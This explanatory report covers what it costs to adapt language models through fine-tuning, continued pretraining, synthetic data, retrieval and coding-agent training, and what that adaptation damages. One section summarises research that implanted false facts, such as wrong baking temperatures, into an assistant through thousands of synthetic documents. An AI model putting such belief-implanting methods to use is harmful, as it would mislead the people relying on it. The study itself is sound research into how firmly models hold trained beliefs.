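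SFT is the better choice when an organisation will repeat a narrow task thousands of times, and either prompting doesn't work well enough or the data can't leave the organisation. A few hundred to 2,000 real inputs are a reasonable start. If the score is still rising at 2,000, adding more examples is cheaper than switching to a different method.

Continued pretraining makes sense when the model must answer open questions in a field or language that its pretraining barely covered, and the organisation has several billion tokens of relevant text. Ordinary English-language medicine probably doesn't meet the first condition. For answers that must be factually exact, Doll and colleagues recommend letting the model look things up in curated medical sources. Before paying for a full run, an organisation can train a 7-billion-parameter model on 3 or 4 billion tokens for about $250 and compare the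 result with the original model, giving both the same three-example prompt. It should also test the next larger general model, which may do better without further training.

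## What does it cost to add new facts or a new language?

Teaching an 8-billion-parameter model the contents of 265 articles and short books would cost about $7,000 at late-2026 prices, nearly all of it for writing the training text. Retrieval, which looks up relevant passages and puts them in the prompt, costs about a hundredth of a cent per question and gave more correct answers. The GPU time to add a new language to a small model can cost under $1,000, but only if billions of tokens of text exist in that language.

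### Why one statement isn't enough

A model can repeat a sentence from its training data word for word and still fail to answer a question about it. In Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained models on biographies of invented people. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about some of these people and tested them on questions about the rest.

According to Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a model answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly when trained on one biography per person, and more than 96.6% when trained on five versions of each, reworded and with the sentences shuffled. Without such variety, accuracy can be as low as 0%, regardless of any later fine-tuning.

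Allen-Zhu and Li traced the difference to where the model stores a fact. After varied training, simple classifiers could read a person's details from the model's internal signals at the person's name. Without varied training, the details could be spread over other words in the biography. For example, if a birthday always follows the same sentence about a university, the model may learn to produce the birthday only after that sentence, and a question doesn't contain it.

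Mixing questions into pretraining also helped, raising accuracy to over 85% with only one biography per person. Raghavendra and colleagues trained Llama 3 on questions from the start, which may be why they could teach it news events with a single question about each.

### More false answers about old facts

Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can also make a model less accurate about facts it already knew. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, and short questions such as who founded an organisation. They put each question to the model in ten different prompts and collected 17 answers per prompt. They counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, as they were for 36% of the facts.

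The researchers then fine-tuned the model on sets of about 6,000 questions, varying the share of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on other questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes, it answered every training question correctly, but the test accuracy of a model trained only on unknown facts had fallen from 37.5% to 25.8%. On test questions that the original model had consistently answered correctly, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

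The researchers fitted a simple formula to the results:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U,

where accuracy is in percent, and K and U are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. If half of the training facts are unknown, learning all of them should cost 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. The measured accuracy for such a set fell from 43.0% at its best point to 38.8% after 50 passes, which is the same drop.

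Later research suggests how this happens. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Sun et al., 2025) found that a newly learned answer becomes more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model that has just learned the name of one town may give it as the answer to questions about other towns.

Stopping training early avoids most of the damage, but the model then learns few of the new facts. If the aim was to teach a format, removing the unknown facts from the training data also works. To find the unknown facts in 6,000 examples, the model has to generate about a million short answers, which would cost a few dollars with an 8-billion-parameter model.

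Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then answered only 58.7% of the test questions but got 61.8% of those right. It therefore got 36% of all the questions right, compared with 43% for the model that always answered, so it also declined some questions it could have answered correctly. They tested only one model, with short answers, and the effect may be different in longer texts.

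### From 1.3 million tokens to 455 million

A company's manuals may state each fact only once. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, dealt with this by having a model write many new texts about the same documents. Their source was 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens in all. Their method, EntiGraph, has two steps:

1. GPT-4 Turbo lists the people, places and concepts in a document.
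2. It receives the document again with two or three items from the list, and writes about how they are related. This is repeated for many combinations.

The result was 455 million tokens, 350 times as many as in the source. Yang and colleagues trained the Llama 3 8B base model on this text twice, mixing in 10% general web text. They tested it on 4,609 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and also tried giving models access to the documents:

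| Model and method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, without the documents | 39.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on the 455 million tokens | 56.2% |
| Llama 3 8B with retrieval | 60.4% |
| Trained Llama 3 8B with retrieval | 62.6% |
| GPT-4, without the documents | 51.3% |
| GPT-4, given the right document | 86.1% |

Training on the original 1.3 million tokens alone made Llama 3 slightly worse. Adding simple paraphrases helped, but accuracy rose more slowly as the researchers added more, and they stopped at 38 million tokens. With EntiGraph, each tenfold increase in tokens raised accuracy by about the same number of points, up to the full 455 million.

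The new texts contain no facts that weren't in the source, but they put together facts that the source states far apart. Yang and colleagues describe the expected curve as

accuracy ≈ p + C × [1 − Σ μₖ × (1 − aₖ)^t].

Here t is the number of new texts, and p is the share of relationships that the source states directly. C is the most that rewriting can add, which is limited because some relationships can't be deduced from the source. Each aₖ is the chance that one new text covers a relationship of type k, and μₖ is the share of relationships of that type. If aₖ is 1 in 1,000, a relationship of that type has a 63% chance of being covered at least once in 1,000 texts and a 95% chance in 3,000. The model learns the easily covered relationships first, so later texts add less, and the curve should eventually level off.

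Writing 455 million tokens would cost about $6,800 at the $15 per million used earlier for Kimi K3, not counting the source documents the model reads with every request. The training cost is less clear. Yang and colleagues report 41 hours on eight H100s, or about $900 at $2.74 per GPU-hour. But they give a speed of 6,090 tokens per second for all eight cards, which works out to a tenth of Olmo 3's speed per card. If 6,090 is the speed of one card, training would have cost only about $115, much closer to the compute rule's estimate.

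The researchers also generated question-and-answer pairs directly. Llama 3 reached similar accuracy with 28 million tokens of these, but generating them cost over $5,000 because the writing model had to process a whole article to produce a few short questions. EntiGraph text is much cheaper per token and isn't designed for one kind of test. After ordinary assistant training, the EntiGraph model could also summarise the articles without being given their text, with about as few false claims as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

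This suggests that new facts don't have to cause the errors that Gekhman and colleagues found. They trained their model on each fact in one form up to 50 times, while Llama 3 was trained on many different texts, twice each. But the summaries test only the new material, so they don't show whether the model became less accurate about older facts. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) presents the same experiment, again with Llama 3 8B, so it adds no evidence about newer models.

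### The price of looking it up

For retrieval, Yang and colleagues left the model's weights unchanged. They split the documents into chunks and used an embedding model to turn each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the software finds the chunks whose numbers are most similar to the question's, uses another model to rank them, and adds the highest-ranked ones to the prompt.

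Adding eight chunks of 500 tokens each to the prompt of an 8-billion-parameter model costs 0.012 cents per question, by the same calculation as for a system prompt. Indexing 1.3 million tokens should cost a few cents. A commercial search or ranking service would add its own fees, but without them $7,000 pays for the added tokens in more than 50 million questions. Retrieval is also easier to keep up to date, because a changed document only needs a new index entry.

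Retrieval found the right article for 99.6% of the questions, but Llama 3 still got about 40% of them wrong, so most of its errors came from how it used the text. GPT-4 scored 86%, which suggests that a stronger model would help far more than training on the documents, which gained only 2.2 points when added to retrieval.

Training makes more sense when the model can't access the documents during use, or when a question draws on too many of them to fit in a prompt. But it can also weaken a finished assistant's other learned behaviors, as Lu (2025) found in *On-Policy Distillation* when training a model on new knowledge to serve as an internal company assistant.

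### How firmly a model holds an implanted fact

A model may give a newly taught answer when asked directly but ignore it in other situations. Slocum, Minder and colleagues tested this in *Believe It or Not* (2025) by teaching 24 false facts, usually one at a time, to Llama 3.3 70B, a model already trained as an assistant. One was that cakes are normally baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, that treated the fact as true. The researchers trained a LoRA adapter on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages kept the model from mentioning the fact in unrelated conversations.

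The model then used the facts in tasks that didn't mention them. For instance, when asked to write code for a smart oven, it could set the wrong baking temperature. It usually kept treating the implanted facts as true even after the researchers told it that its training had included something false, or had another model argue against the facts over four turns. Implanted facts also persisted in Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model, when it reasoned for longer.

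The best of 20 system prompts worked about as well in ordinary tasks, but the model often abandoned the fact when challenged. AlphaEdit, which directly changes the weights associated with a fact, did poorly throughout. Documents of many kinds also worked better than paraphrases of one description, which agrees with the findings of Allen-Zhu and Li and of Yang and colleagues.

Training worked less well for facts that contradict basic knowledge. After training on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law in physics problems but marked it as false when asked to find errors in a text. A real event from after the model's pretraining should be easier to teach, since nothing in the earlier data contradicts it.

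If the documents average 500 tokens, one pass through all 80,000 takes about eight H100-hours and costs $21. Writing the 40,000 synthetic ones would cost $300 at the price used above, or about twice that with the revision step the researchers included. The EntiGraph text costs about $26 per article. Teaching a model one claim that holds up under challenge can therefore cost more than teaching it enough about ten articles to answer some questions about them.

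### A language with plenty of text

Continued pretraining works much the same way for a widely written language as it does for a professional field. In *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) took TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters already trained on English, and trained it on 120 billion tokens of Portuguese web text. The resulting model, Curió, beat Tucano, a model of the same size that other researchers had trained on Portuguese from scratch. Further training in Portuguese also improved performance more than further training in English.

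They describe an earlier project, Sabiá, which used only 10 billion tokens and still made Meta's original Llama models substantially better at Portuguese. The GPU-hours here are estimates from the compute rule:

| Model | Portuguese tokens | H100-hours | Cost at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curió 1.1B | 120 billion | 550 | $1,500 |
| Sabiá 7B | 10 billion | 290 | $800 |
| Sabiá 65B | 10 billion | 2,700 | $7,400 |

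Collecting the text also took a lot of work. Almeida and colleagues took pages from three snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web in which about 2% of pages are Portuguese. They extracted only the main text of each page, which cut the average snapshot from about 100 billion tokens to 45 billion, and removing duplicates cut another 40% of the pages. They also trained classifiers to recognise educational, scientific and toxic text in Portuguese.

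The three snapshots yielded 126 billion tokens in total. A language with a thousandth as many pages would yield about 126 million, far too few for the same approach.

If the model already handles a language fairly well, more training may improve it only slightly. KordAI's *Kord Translate ENTH V2 8B* (2026) is a version of Qwen3 8B that learned Thai–English translation from DeepSeek-V4. It scored slightly below the original Qwen model on two standard translation measures.

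Estonian is a more encouraging case. In *qwen38-et adapters*, the non-commercial developer pertai reports that Qwen3.8-27B with LoRA adapters scored 85.3%, compared with 84.3% for Gemini and 81.7% for GPT. But the test has only 200 tasks, and pertai wrote it. The adapters also work only with the model's reasoning switched off.

### Teaching Lao to a model that answers in Thai

The same Qwen3.8-27B answered in Thai when asked for Lao. Together AI's *Distilling Kimi-K3.1-Pro into Qwen3.8-27B* describes how the company distilled Lao translation into the model from a much larger one. The student reached 93% of the teacher's score and kept its ability in Thai. Together AI used its own paid post-training service, which the post promotes, so the company has a commercial interest in a good result.

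The 93% is relative to the teacher, Kimi. If Kimi scored 40 on a translation measure, the student would score about 37, and whether that is good Lao depends on how good Kimi's Lao is. A model that answers in Thai would score very low on a Lao test, so part of the gain probably came just from switching to Lao.

Lao and Thai are closely related but use different scripts, and Qwen could probably reuse much of its Thai to learn Lao. A language without a close relative in the pretraining data would therefore probably be harder to teach. Because the two languages are so similar, training on Lao could easily have led Qwen to mix them up, so it is important that it kept its Thai. Translation is a narrow task, so the result is weak evidence of whether the model can converse in Lao or answer questions about Laos.

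A project like this can be cheap. Suppose someone buys 50,000 translations of 200 tokens each and trains a LoRA adapter on them three times. These amounts are assumptions, not Together AI's figures. At $15 per million tokens, the translations cost $150, and training a 27-billion-parameter model takes a little over two H100-hours, or $6. Running the teacher oneself is much harder. Moonshot AI offers the weights for download on its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page, but the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 H100s.

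### When the tokenizer doesn't fit

The assumption of 200 tokens per translation may be too low for Lao. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, has a fixed vocabulary that its developers build from character sequences common in their sample text. If a script was rare in the sample, the vocabulary has few tokens for it, and the tokenizer may have to split its letters into bytes. A Lao letter takes three bytes in the standard encoding, so it can take up to three tokens. English averages about four characters per token, so in the worst case a Lao text needs about 12 times as many tokens as an English text with the same number of characters. Portuguese and Estonian mostly avoid this problem because they use the Latin alphabet.

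If a developer trains a 7-billion-parameter model on a billion characters of Lao, one pass costs about $240 at three tokens per character, or $40 with a tokenizer that fits two characters into each token. Using the model adds a larger expense later, because at three tokens per character it needs six times as many steps to write every answer. A prompt limit of 8,192 tokens would also hold only about 2,700 Lao characters at that rate, so long documents and retrieved passages may not fit.

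The developer can add Lao tokens to the vocabulary. But if the model represents each token with 4,096 numbers, 10,000 new tokens need about 41 million numbers for reading and usually as many again for writing. Learning these takes a large amount of text, which a rare language lacks. With little text, it is usually better to choose a starting model whose tokenizer already covers the script. The developer can check this in a few minutes, without a GPU, by running a page of the language through each candidate's tokenizer and counting the tokens.

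## What does adaptation damage, and what does it cost to prevent that?

Fine-tuning that costs under a dollar can lower a reasoning model's school maths score by as much as 55 points. Some ways of preventing this are free, such as changing the format of the training examples. Another is to replace supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning, which can make a small run about ninety times as expensive.

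Forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model learns something new. It happens because many abilities depend on the same weights, while SFT scores only the new examples. An update that improves answers about chemistry may make answers about maths worse, and the training loss won't show it. Together AI therefore also tested its Lao translation model on Thai. Anyone who still has the original weights can restore them, but they have to notice the damage first, and testing for it can cost more than the training did.

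### When a reasoning model stops reasoning

In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) used LoRA to train four reasoning models on 2,674 chemistry questions, going through the data three times. The training answers included short explanations but not reasoning traces, the separate working that these models write before they answer. Every 100 steps, the researchers gave each model 256 questions from each of three tests, covering chemistry, school maths (GSM8K) and programming (EvalPlus). They counted a trace as valid if it was complete, wasn't empty and could be separated from the answer.

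The table shows scores before and after training, using each model's usual format for examples without reasoning:

| Model | Chemistry: correct | Chemistry: valid traces | Maths: correct | Maths: valid traces | Maths: correct when the trace is valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.9% → 54.1% | 73.0% → 0% | 95.3% → 79.5% | 98.4% → 60.2% | 96.8% → 98.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 23.8% → 19.9% | 83.6% → 59.2% | 96.5% → 41.4% | 99.6% → 44.9% | 96.9% → 92.2% |
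| Llama-R1-8B | 32.4% → 54.5% | 57.4% → 0.2% | 85.9% → 69.9% | 93.8% → 58.6% | 89.2% → 76.0% |
| Nemotron-7B | 34.0% → 53.5% | 73.0% → 0% | 94.5% → 92.4% | 100% → 99.4% | 94.5% → 92.5% |

The share of Qwen's chemistry answers with a valid reasoning trace fell to about 10% after some 1,600 examples, less than one pass through the data. For chemistry alone the run was arguably a success, since the trained model got more questions right without reasoning than the original did with a valid trace (39.6%). Someone who checked only chemistry accuracy would have missed the harm, which shows up in maths.

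A model's accuracy with and without a valid trace add up to its total score:

accuracy = v × (accuracy with a valid trace) + (1 − v) × (accuracy without one),

where v is the share of answers with a valid trace. For Qwen in maths, 79.5 = 0.602 × 98.4 + 0.398 × 51, so it got about 51% right without one. But this 51% covers two different failures. In 18.2% of all answers the reasoning broke off before it was complete, and in 21.7% it was empty. If every broken-off answer was wrong, Qwen must have got about 93% of the empty ones right. Skipping the reasoning therefore did little harm on these fairly easy problems, and most of the lost points came from reasoning that never reached an answer. Olmo's invalid traces in maths all broke off, nearly always long before the length limit, and its accuracy without a valid trace was about zero.

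Llama-R1's accuracy also fell when its traces were valid, so its reasoning may have become worse as well as less frequent. Qwen's reasoning apparently didn't get worse, since GPT-5 mini judged 94 of 100 valid maths traces correct before training and 92 of 100 afterwards. Programming scores changed little except Llama-R1's, which dropped from 66.8% to 58.4%.

Part of the cause is how the training examples represent missing reasoning. Qwen's usual format puts an empty reasoning block before each answer, which teaches the model to leave the block empty. When Twist and colleagues left the block out, Qwen kept a maths score of 96.3% and still reached 52.3% in chemistry. Olmo needed the opposite change. Its usual format has no block, and adding an empty one raised its final maths score from 41.4% to 74.8%. Neither change costs anything, but an operator has to try both formats to find which suits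 the model.

Another free remedy, masking, keeps the empty block but excludes it from the loss. Qwen then scored 96.5% in maths and kept valid traces in 81% of its chemistry answers, but its chemistry accuracy reached only 42.8%. Qwen did better when GPT-5 mini wrote the missing reasoning, scoring 50.8% in chemistry and 96.7% in maths, with almost no invalid traces in either. At the $15 per million tokens used earlier for Kimi K3, these traces would cost at most about $210. But the same traces made Olmo much worse, and its maths score fell to 21.1%.

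Each run took about a day on one H200, which costs $165 at the price quoted earlier. By the compute rule, training needs only minutes and costs less than a dollar, so nearly all of the $165 went on the 20 rounds of tests, at about $8 each. An operator could test less often, but one who ran no tests would miss this kind of damage.

### Facts that assistants recall less well

A developer's own post-training can also weaken abilities from pretraining. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) compared base models with the finished assistants made from them. They tested the models on the areas of 100 places, such as lakes, sampling 8 to 12 answers per question and accepting the most common one if it was within 5% of the true figure. The base models completed sentences like "The area of X is", while the assistants got both these sentences and ordinary questions.

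| Model family | Base model | Assistant, questions | Assistant, sentences | Correct answer in at least one sample, base → assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% | 37% | 32% | 84% → 47% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88% | 59% | 58% | 95% → 69% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 64% | 64% | 82% → 77% |
| Mistral Nemo | 71% | 63% | 66% | 90% → 87% |

The two 27-billion-parameter Gemma models lost 8 and 29 points, so the loss evidently depends on how a developer does post-training. The loss was also smaller on the full task, which included questions about borders, stock exchanges, award winners and places of death. With the same prompts and procedure for both versions, the assistants' average F1 was 8.5 points lower for both Gemma 3 models, 1.6 points for Mistral Nemo and no lower for Gemma 2. The study's headline figure of 11.6 points for Gemma 3 27B is larger because it also includes the effect of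 a change in prompting.

The tuned Gemma 3 model gives users fewer correct answers. Khalil and Mourad conclude that it forgot facts, but a fact that doesn't appear in a dozen samples may still be in the weights, and the model may just be less likely to produce it. Their experiment can't show which explanation is right.

Someone who mainly needs factual recall can avoid the loss by using the base model, if the developer has released it. Testing one version takes about one GPU-hour, or $2.74. Using it is more expensive, because the researchers' final system generates 64 to 256 short answers to each question and keeps those that recur.

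### The trade between learning and forgetting

After each training run, the model can be scored on the new task and on its old abilities. Longer training usually raises the first score and lowers the second. When researchers plot the two scores for many runs, the best combinations form a curve called the Pareto frontier, along which the model can't learn more without forgetting more. Lowering the learning rate mostly moves the result along this curve, while a better method shifts the curve so that the model forgets less for the same gain.

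Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant on maths, science questions or tool use. They then measured forgetting on six tests, including general knowledge, common sense and instruction following. At the same score on the new task, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than SFT. The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's:

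KL = average over prompts of Σ p₀(y) × log [p₀(y) / p(y)],

where p₀ is the original model's probability for an answer y and p is the trained model's.

Suppose a question has two correct answers and the original model gives each half the time. SFT on examples that always use the first answer might shift the probabilities to 95% and 5%. The KL is then 0.5 × log(0.5/0.95) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.05), or 0.83, although the model is no more accurate than before. Reinforcement learning rewards both answers equally, so it doesn't push the model toward either one, and the KL stays near zero.

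In a small image-recognition experiment, KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the total size of the weight changes explained only 34%. In the language models, KL explained 71%. That still makes it useful to an operator, who can calculate it during training without testing old abilities. Nobody has explained why a shift on the new task damages performance on unrelated tasks. Larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, started from higher scores but faced the same trade-off when trained with SFT on science questions.

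### What prevention costs

These are estimates for a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, at $2.74 per H100-hour:

| Method | Cost of the final run |
|---|---|
| SFT, three passes | $0.24 |
| SFT with a lower learning rate | $0.24 |
| SFT with LoRA | $0.16 |
| SFT with 10% general data | $0.27 |
| Training on the model's own outputs | $0.96 |
| Reinforcement learning, one pass with 64 attempts per problem | $22 |

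Twist and colleagues tried three learning rates, with one run per model at each. At the lower rates, the models generally kept their reasoning traces longer but learned less chemistry. Qwen and Nemotron lost their chemistry traces quickly at every rate. Stopping training earlier can help more. The Olmo version that did best in chemistry was saved partway through training. It scored 29.3% in chemistry and 79.9% in maths, while the final version scored 19.9% and 41.4%. Stopping early adds the work of saving and testing intermediate versions.

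In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman, Portes and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, now an old model, on 20 billion tokens of Python code. Updating all the weights gave 26.3% on coding problems and an average of 54.5% on three tests of common sense and school science. Their best LoRA adapter scored lower on coding, at 22.4%, but higher on the other tests, at 61.7%. Full training had reached 21.8% on coding after 4 billion tokens. By the compute rule, those 4 billion tokens cost about $320, while 20 billion tokens with LoRA cost about $1,070. LoRA is cheaper per token, but it cost over three times as much to reach roughly the same coding score.

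LoRA did better with 73 million tokens of coding questions and answers, where a large adapter matched full training's score and forgot less. For maths, full training offered the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. Biderman and colleagues therefore recommend LoRA for SFT but not for continued pretraining. But LoRA doesn't reliably prevent forgetting. According to *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024), it can cause more forgetting than full training at high learning rates, and the reasoning models that stopped reasoning had all been trained with LoRA. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that a penalty that holds the adapter closer to the original model reduced forgetting by about 4 points.

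**Replay** mixes data like the model's earlier training data into the new set. If this general data makes up a share s of the total and the amount of new data stays the same, the cost rises by s / (1 − s), or 11% for a 10% share. At that share, replay adds 5.6 billion tokens and $440 to a $4,000 run on 50 billion tokens, and 111 examples and 3 cents to the thousand-example run. The developer could also keep the larger run at 50 billion tokens by replacing 5 billion of the new ones, which adds no cost but leaves the model less new data to learn from.

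The replay data may be harder to get. Web text is free and suits a base model, but a finished assistant needs example conversations, which many developers don't publish. The original model can instead write answers to general prompts, and generating 111 answers takes less than a minute of GPU time. A 10% share of replay data is common but unproven. The EntiGraph experiment used that share, and Que and colleagues used 7.6% in their chemistry example. Replay mainly protects the kinds of output its data contains, so ordinary web text probably won't preserve reasoning traces.

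**The model's own outputs.** *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) used one model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees the question and an expert's answer, while the student sees only the question. Training then works as in on-policy distillation, but without a stronger model. On a tool-use task, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 42% of problems alone and 100% when shown the expert's answer, so the student had much to learn from the teacher.

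The method preserved reasoning where SFT damaged it. After SFT on medical answers without reasoning, Olmo-3-7B-Think's accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5% and its answers became 29% shorter. Training the model on its own outputs instead raised accuracy to 43.7% and shortened answers by only 9%. The method takes about 2.5 times the compute of SFT and four times as long, which adds to the cost of renting a GPU. It also depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. On science questions, it beat SFT by seven points with a 14-billion-parameter model and by four with a 7-billion-parameter model, but did worse with a 3-billion-parameter model. It also worked poorly for turning an ordinary assistant into a reasoning model.

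**Reinforcement learning.** The $22 estimate uses the 64 attempts per problem from *RL's Razor* and assumes generation runs at a tenth of training speed. It also requires answers that a program can check, which rules out many tasks. But most of the protection against forgetting seems to come from training on the model's own attempts. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal got a similar trade-off on science questions when they rewarded correct attempts and ignored wrong ones. In another test, SFT on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning itself. One group could therefore pay for the reinforcement learning run and publish the answers, and others could train on them for the price of SFT, at least if they start from the same model.

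## What does it cost to build a coding agent or match a laboratory's own post-training?

Training with about $3,000 of GPU time nearly doubled an open-weight model's score on a standard test of fixing software. Building an assistant that rivals the one a laboratory made from the same base model took 512 GPUs and two months. Cursor and Moonshot AI, which have trained some of the strongest models of this kind, publish their models' scores but not what the training cost.

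### Why long tasks cost more to train

A coding agent needs a copy of a whole software project for each attempt, with a command line, the right libraries and usually a set of tests, whereas a program can check a maths answer by comparing two numbers. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect prepared over 20,000 images of software projects and, for simpler programming problems, ran more than 4,000 isolated environments at once. A command that should take milliseconds took up to 2.5 seconds with standard management software, so the team wrote its own.

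The attempts are also long, and the model must reread the whole conversation before each action. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 100 recorded attempts at coding tasks, scaled to 32,000 tokens. On average, the model wrote 7,700 tokens but reused 749,000 tokens of earlier context over 35 calls. Providers charge much less for context they have stored, but with Claude 3.7 Sonnet this context still made up more than half of the token cost.

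In INTELLECT-3's reinforcement learning, 480 H200 GPUs took about 25 minutes to process 4,096 attempts of up to 65,536 tokens each. That is about three GPU-minutes per attempt, about a hundred times the earlier estimate for 4,000-token maths attempts by a 7-billion-parameter model. Nearly three-quarters of the GPUs were used only to generate attempts.

The agent usually gets its reward only at the end of an attempt. In Prime Intellect's software tasks, an attempt can last 200 turns before the project's tests determine whether it succeeded. Suppose a task takes 50 actions and any wrong action makes the attempt fail. A model that gets each action right 95% of the time succeeds in only 8% of attempts, so many groups of attempts contain no success and the model learns nothing from them. When an attempt fails, the reward also doesn't show which action was wrong.

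Cursor, which makes a code editor, found a partial remedy for its Composer 2.5 model. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), the company inserts a short hint, such as a reminder of which tools are available, at the point where the model went wrong. It then trains the model to act as if it had the hint when the hint is absent. This resembles the self-distillation method that reduced forgetting.

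### A coding agent without reinforcement learning

Shen and colleagues, at the Allen Institute for AI, avoided most of these costs by using supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a teacher model's attempts. They generated the data like this:

1. They pick a function in a software project and tell the teacher that it has a certain type of bug, whether or not it does. The teacher explores the project and changes something.
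2. The teacher writes a description of its change, in the form of a request from a programmer.
3. The teacher starts again with only this description and tries to make the same change.
4. A program compares the two changes and calculates recall = lines in both changes / lines in the first change.

The last step replaces software tests, so the method works on projects without them. The step turned out to be optional with up to 7,400 training examples, since attempts that reproduced none of the original lines were as useful as perfect copies. Shen and colleagues suggest that the student is mainly learning to navigate a project and turn a request into an edit, and that correct code may matter more once it has learned these skills.

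SWE-bench Verified tests coding agents on 500 real problems from 12 Python projects. The agent has to change the code so that failing tests pass and no others break. Qwen 3 32B solved 24.4% of the problems before further training, 33.5% after training on 400 examples and 46.6% after 16,000. Generating the data and training on it cost $75 for 400 examples and $2,987 for 16,000, at $2 per H100-hour. Data generation accounts for 70% of the cost.

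With a stronger teacher, GLM-4.6, the student reached 49.5%. The study's detailed breakdown lists its headline cost of $2,000, or 40 GPU-days, as the cost of matching DeepSWE, an earlier agent that scored 42.2%, so it's unclear whether that figure also applies to the 49.5% result. Generating 16,000 examples with GLM-4.6 through its maker's commercial service would cost about $2,700.

DeepSWE and another agent, SkyRL-Agent, used reinforcement learning on the same Qwen model. DeepSWE took 9,180 H100-hours, and SkyRL-Agent took 4,601 to reach 39.4%. According to Shen and colleagues' fitted curve, their method reaches the same 39.4% for $352, a 26th of SkyRL-Agent's cost. But unlike reinforcement learning, their method is limited by the ability of a teacher model, which must already be able to do the job. The first teacher, GLM-4.5-Air, scored 50.5%.

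The curve is much less useful for predicting higher scores. It has the form

score = c − a × cost^(−b),

where c is the highest score the method could ever reach, about 70% here, and a and b describe how quickly extra spending brings the score closer to it. In one appendix, Shen and colleagues predict that reaching 50% with GLM-4.5-Air would cost $7,000. In another, they give $23,000 for the same target, teacher and provider.

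They also made versions for single projects. For about $1,300, they trained the student on 8,000 examples from Django, a web framework. It then solved 52.2% of the Django problems, compared with 51.2% for its teacher. That difference is within the noise, and the teacher did better when both could use twice as much context. Django is public, so Qwen had probably seen its code in pretraining. Such training might help more with a company's private code, but they didn't test that.

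Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified after finding that frontier models could reproduce solutions from memory. It was the only test Shen and colleagues used. When they tried their agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the agent tried to call a "submit" tool that existed only in its training setup. Small differences in how a tool formats its output could also trap the agent in loops, so they had to write a program to translate between the two setups' formats.

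### Competing with the original developer

Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-3 from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, which has 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active per token. The Chinese company Z.ai had made its own assistant, GLM-4.5-Air, from the same base model, which allows an unusually direct comparison of the two companies' post-training. INTELLECT-3 did better on all six tests that Senghaas and colleagues report. It scored 88.0% against 82.0% on AIME 2025 and 69.3% against 61.5% on LiveCodeBench, but led by only 1.1 points on GPQA, with 74.4% against 73.3%.

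These tests measure reasoning and knowledge, and Prime Intellect ran them itself. None required the model to repair a software project, although its training included such tasks. The results show that an outsider can match a laboratory's post-training in reasoning, but they don't show which model is the better agent.

Before reinforcement learning, Prime Intellect trained the model on about 217 billion tokens of reasoning and conversation examples that others had published. By the compute rule, one pass through them takes around 11,000 H100-hours, or $22,000 at $2 an hour. Buying that much text at $10 per million tokens, the price of output from Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, would cost over $2 million, so the public datasets saved the company far more than this stage of training cost.

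Senghaas and colleagues report using a cluster of 512 H200s for two months, which includes experiments as well as the final runs. If all the GPUs ran throughout, they used about 740,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $1.5 million at $2 an hour or $5.1 million at the $6.88 quoted earlier for an H200. Scores were still rising when the team stopped.

### Where the time goes

The Olmo 3 project shows how much of a post-training budget goes on repeated runs and evaluation. Ettinger and colleagues calculate the $2.75 million for their 32-billion-parameter Think model as

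56 days × 24 hours × 1,024 H100s × $2.

About 47 of those days went on producing the base model. Post-training took the other nine, which come to $442,000 at the same rate. Someone who downloads the base model has to pay only for something like these nine days:

- **Supervised fine-tuning, two days.** The team tried four learning rates at once, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, then spent 12 hours on testing and merging the results. One such run costs $18,000, and all four cost $74,000.
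- **Preference training, several days.** This stage used DPO, the method from the character experiments. Trying the different learning rates should have taken 18 hours, but problems with the cluster stretched it out.
- **Reinforcement learning, five days.** The team lost at least one of them to crashes and other instability.

Evaluation also took a larger share of the computing than in pretraining.

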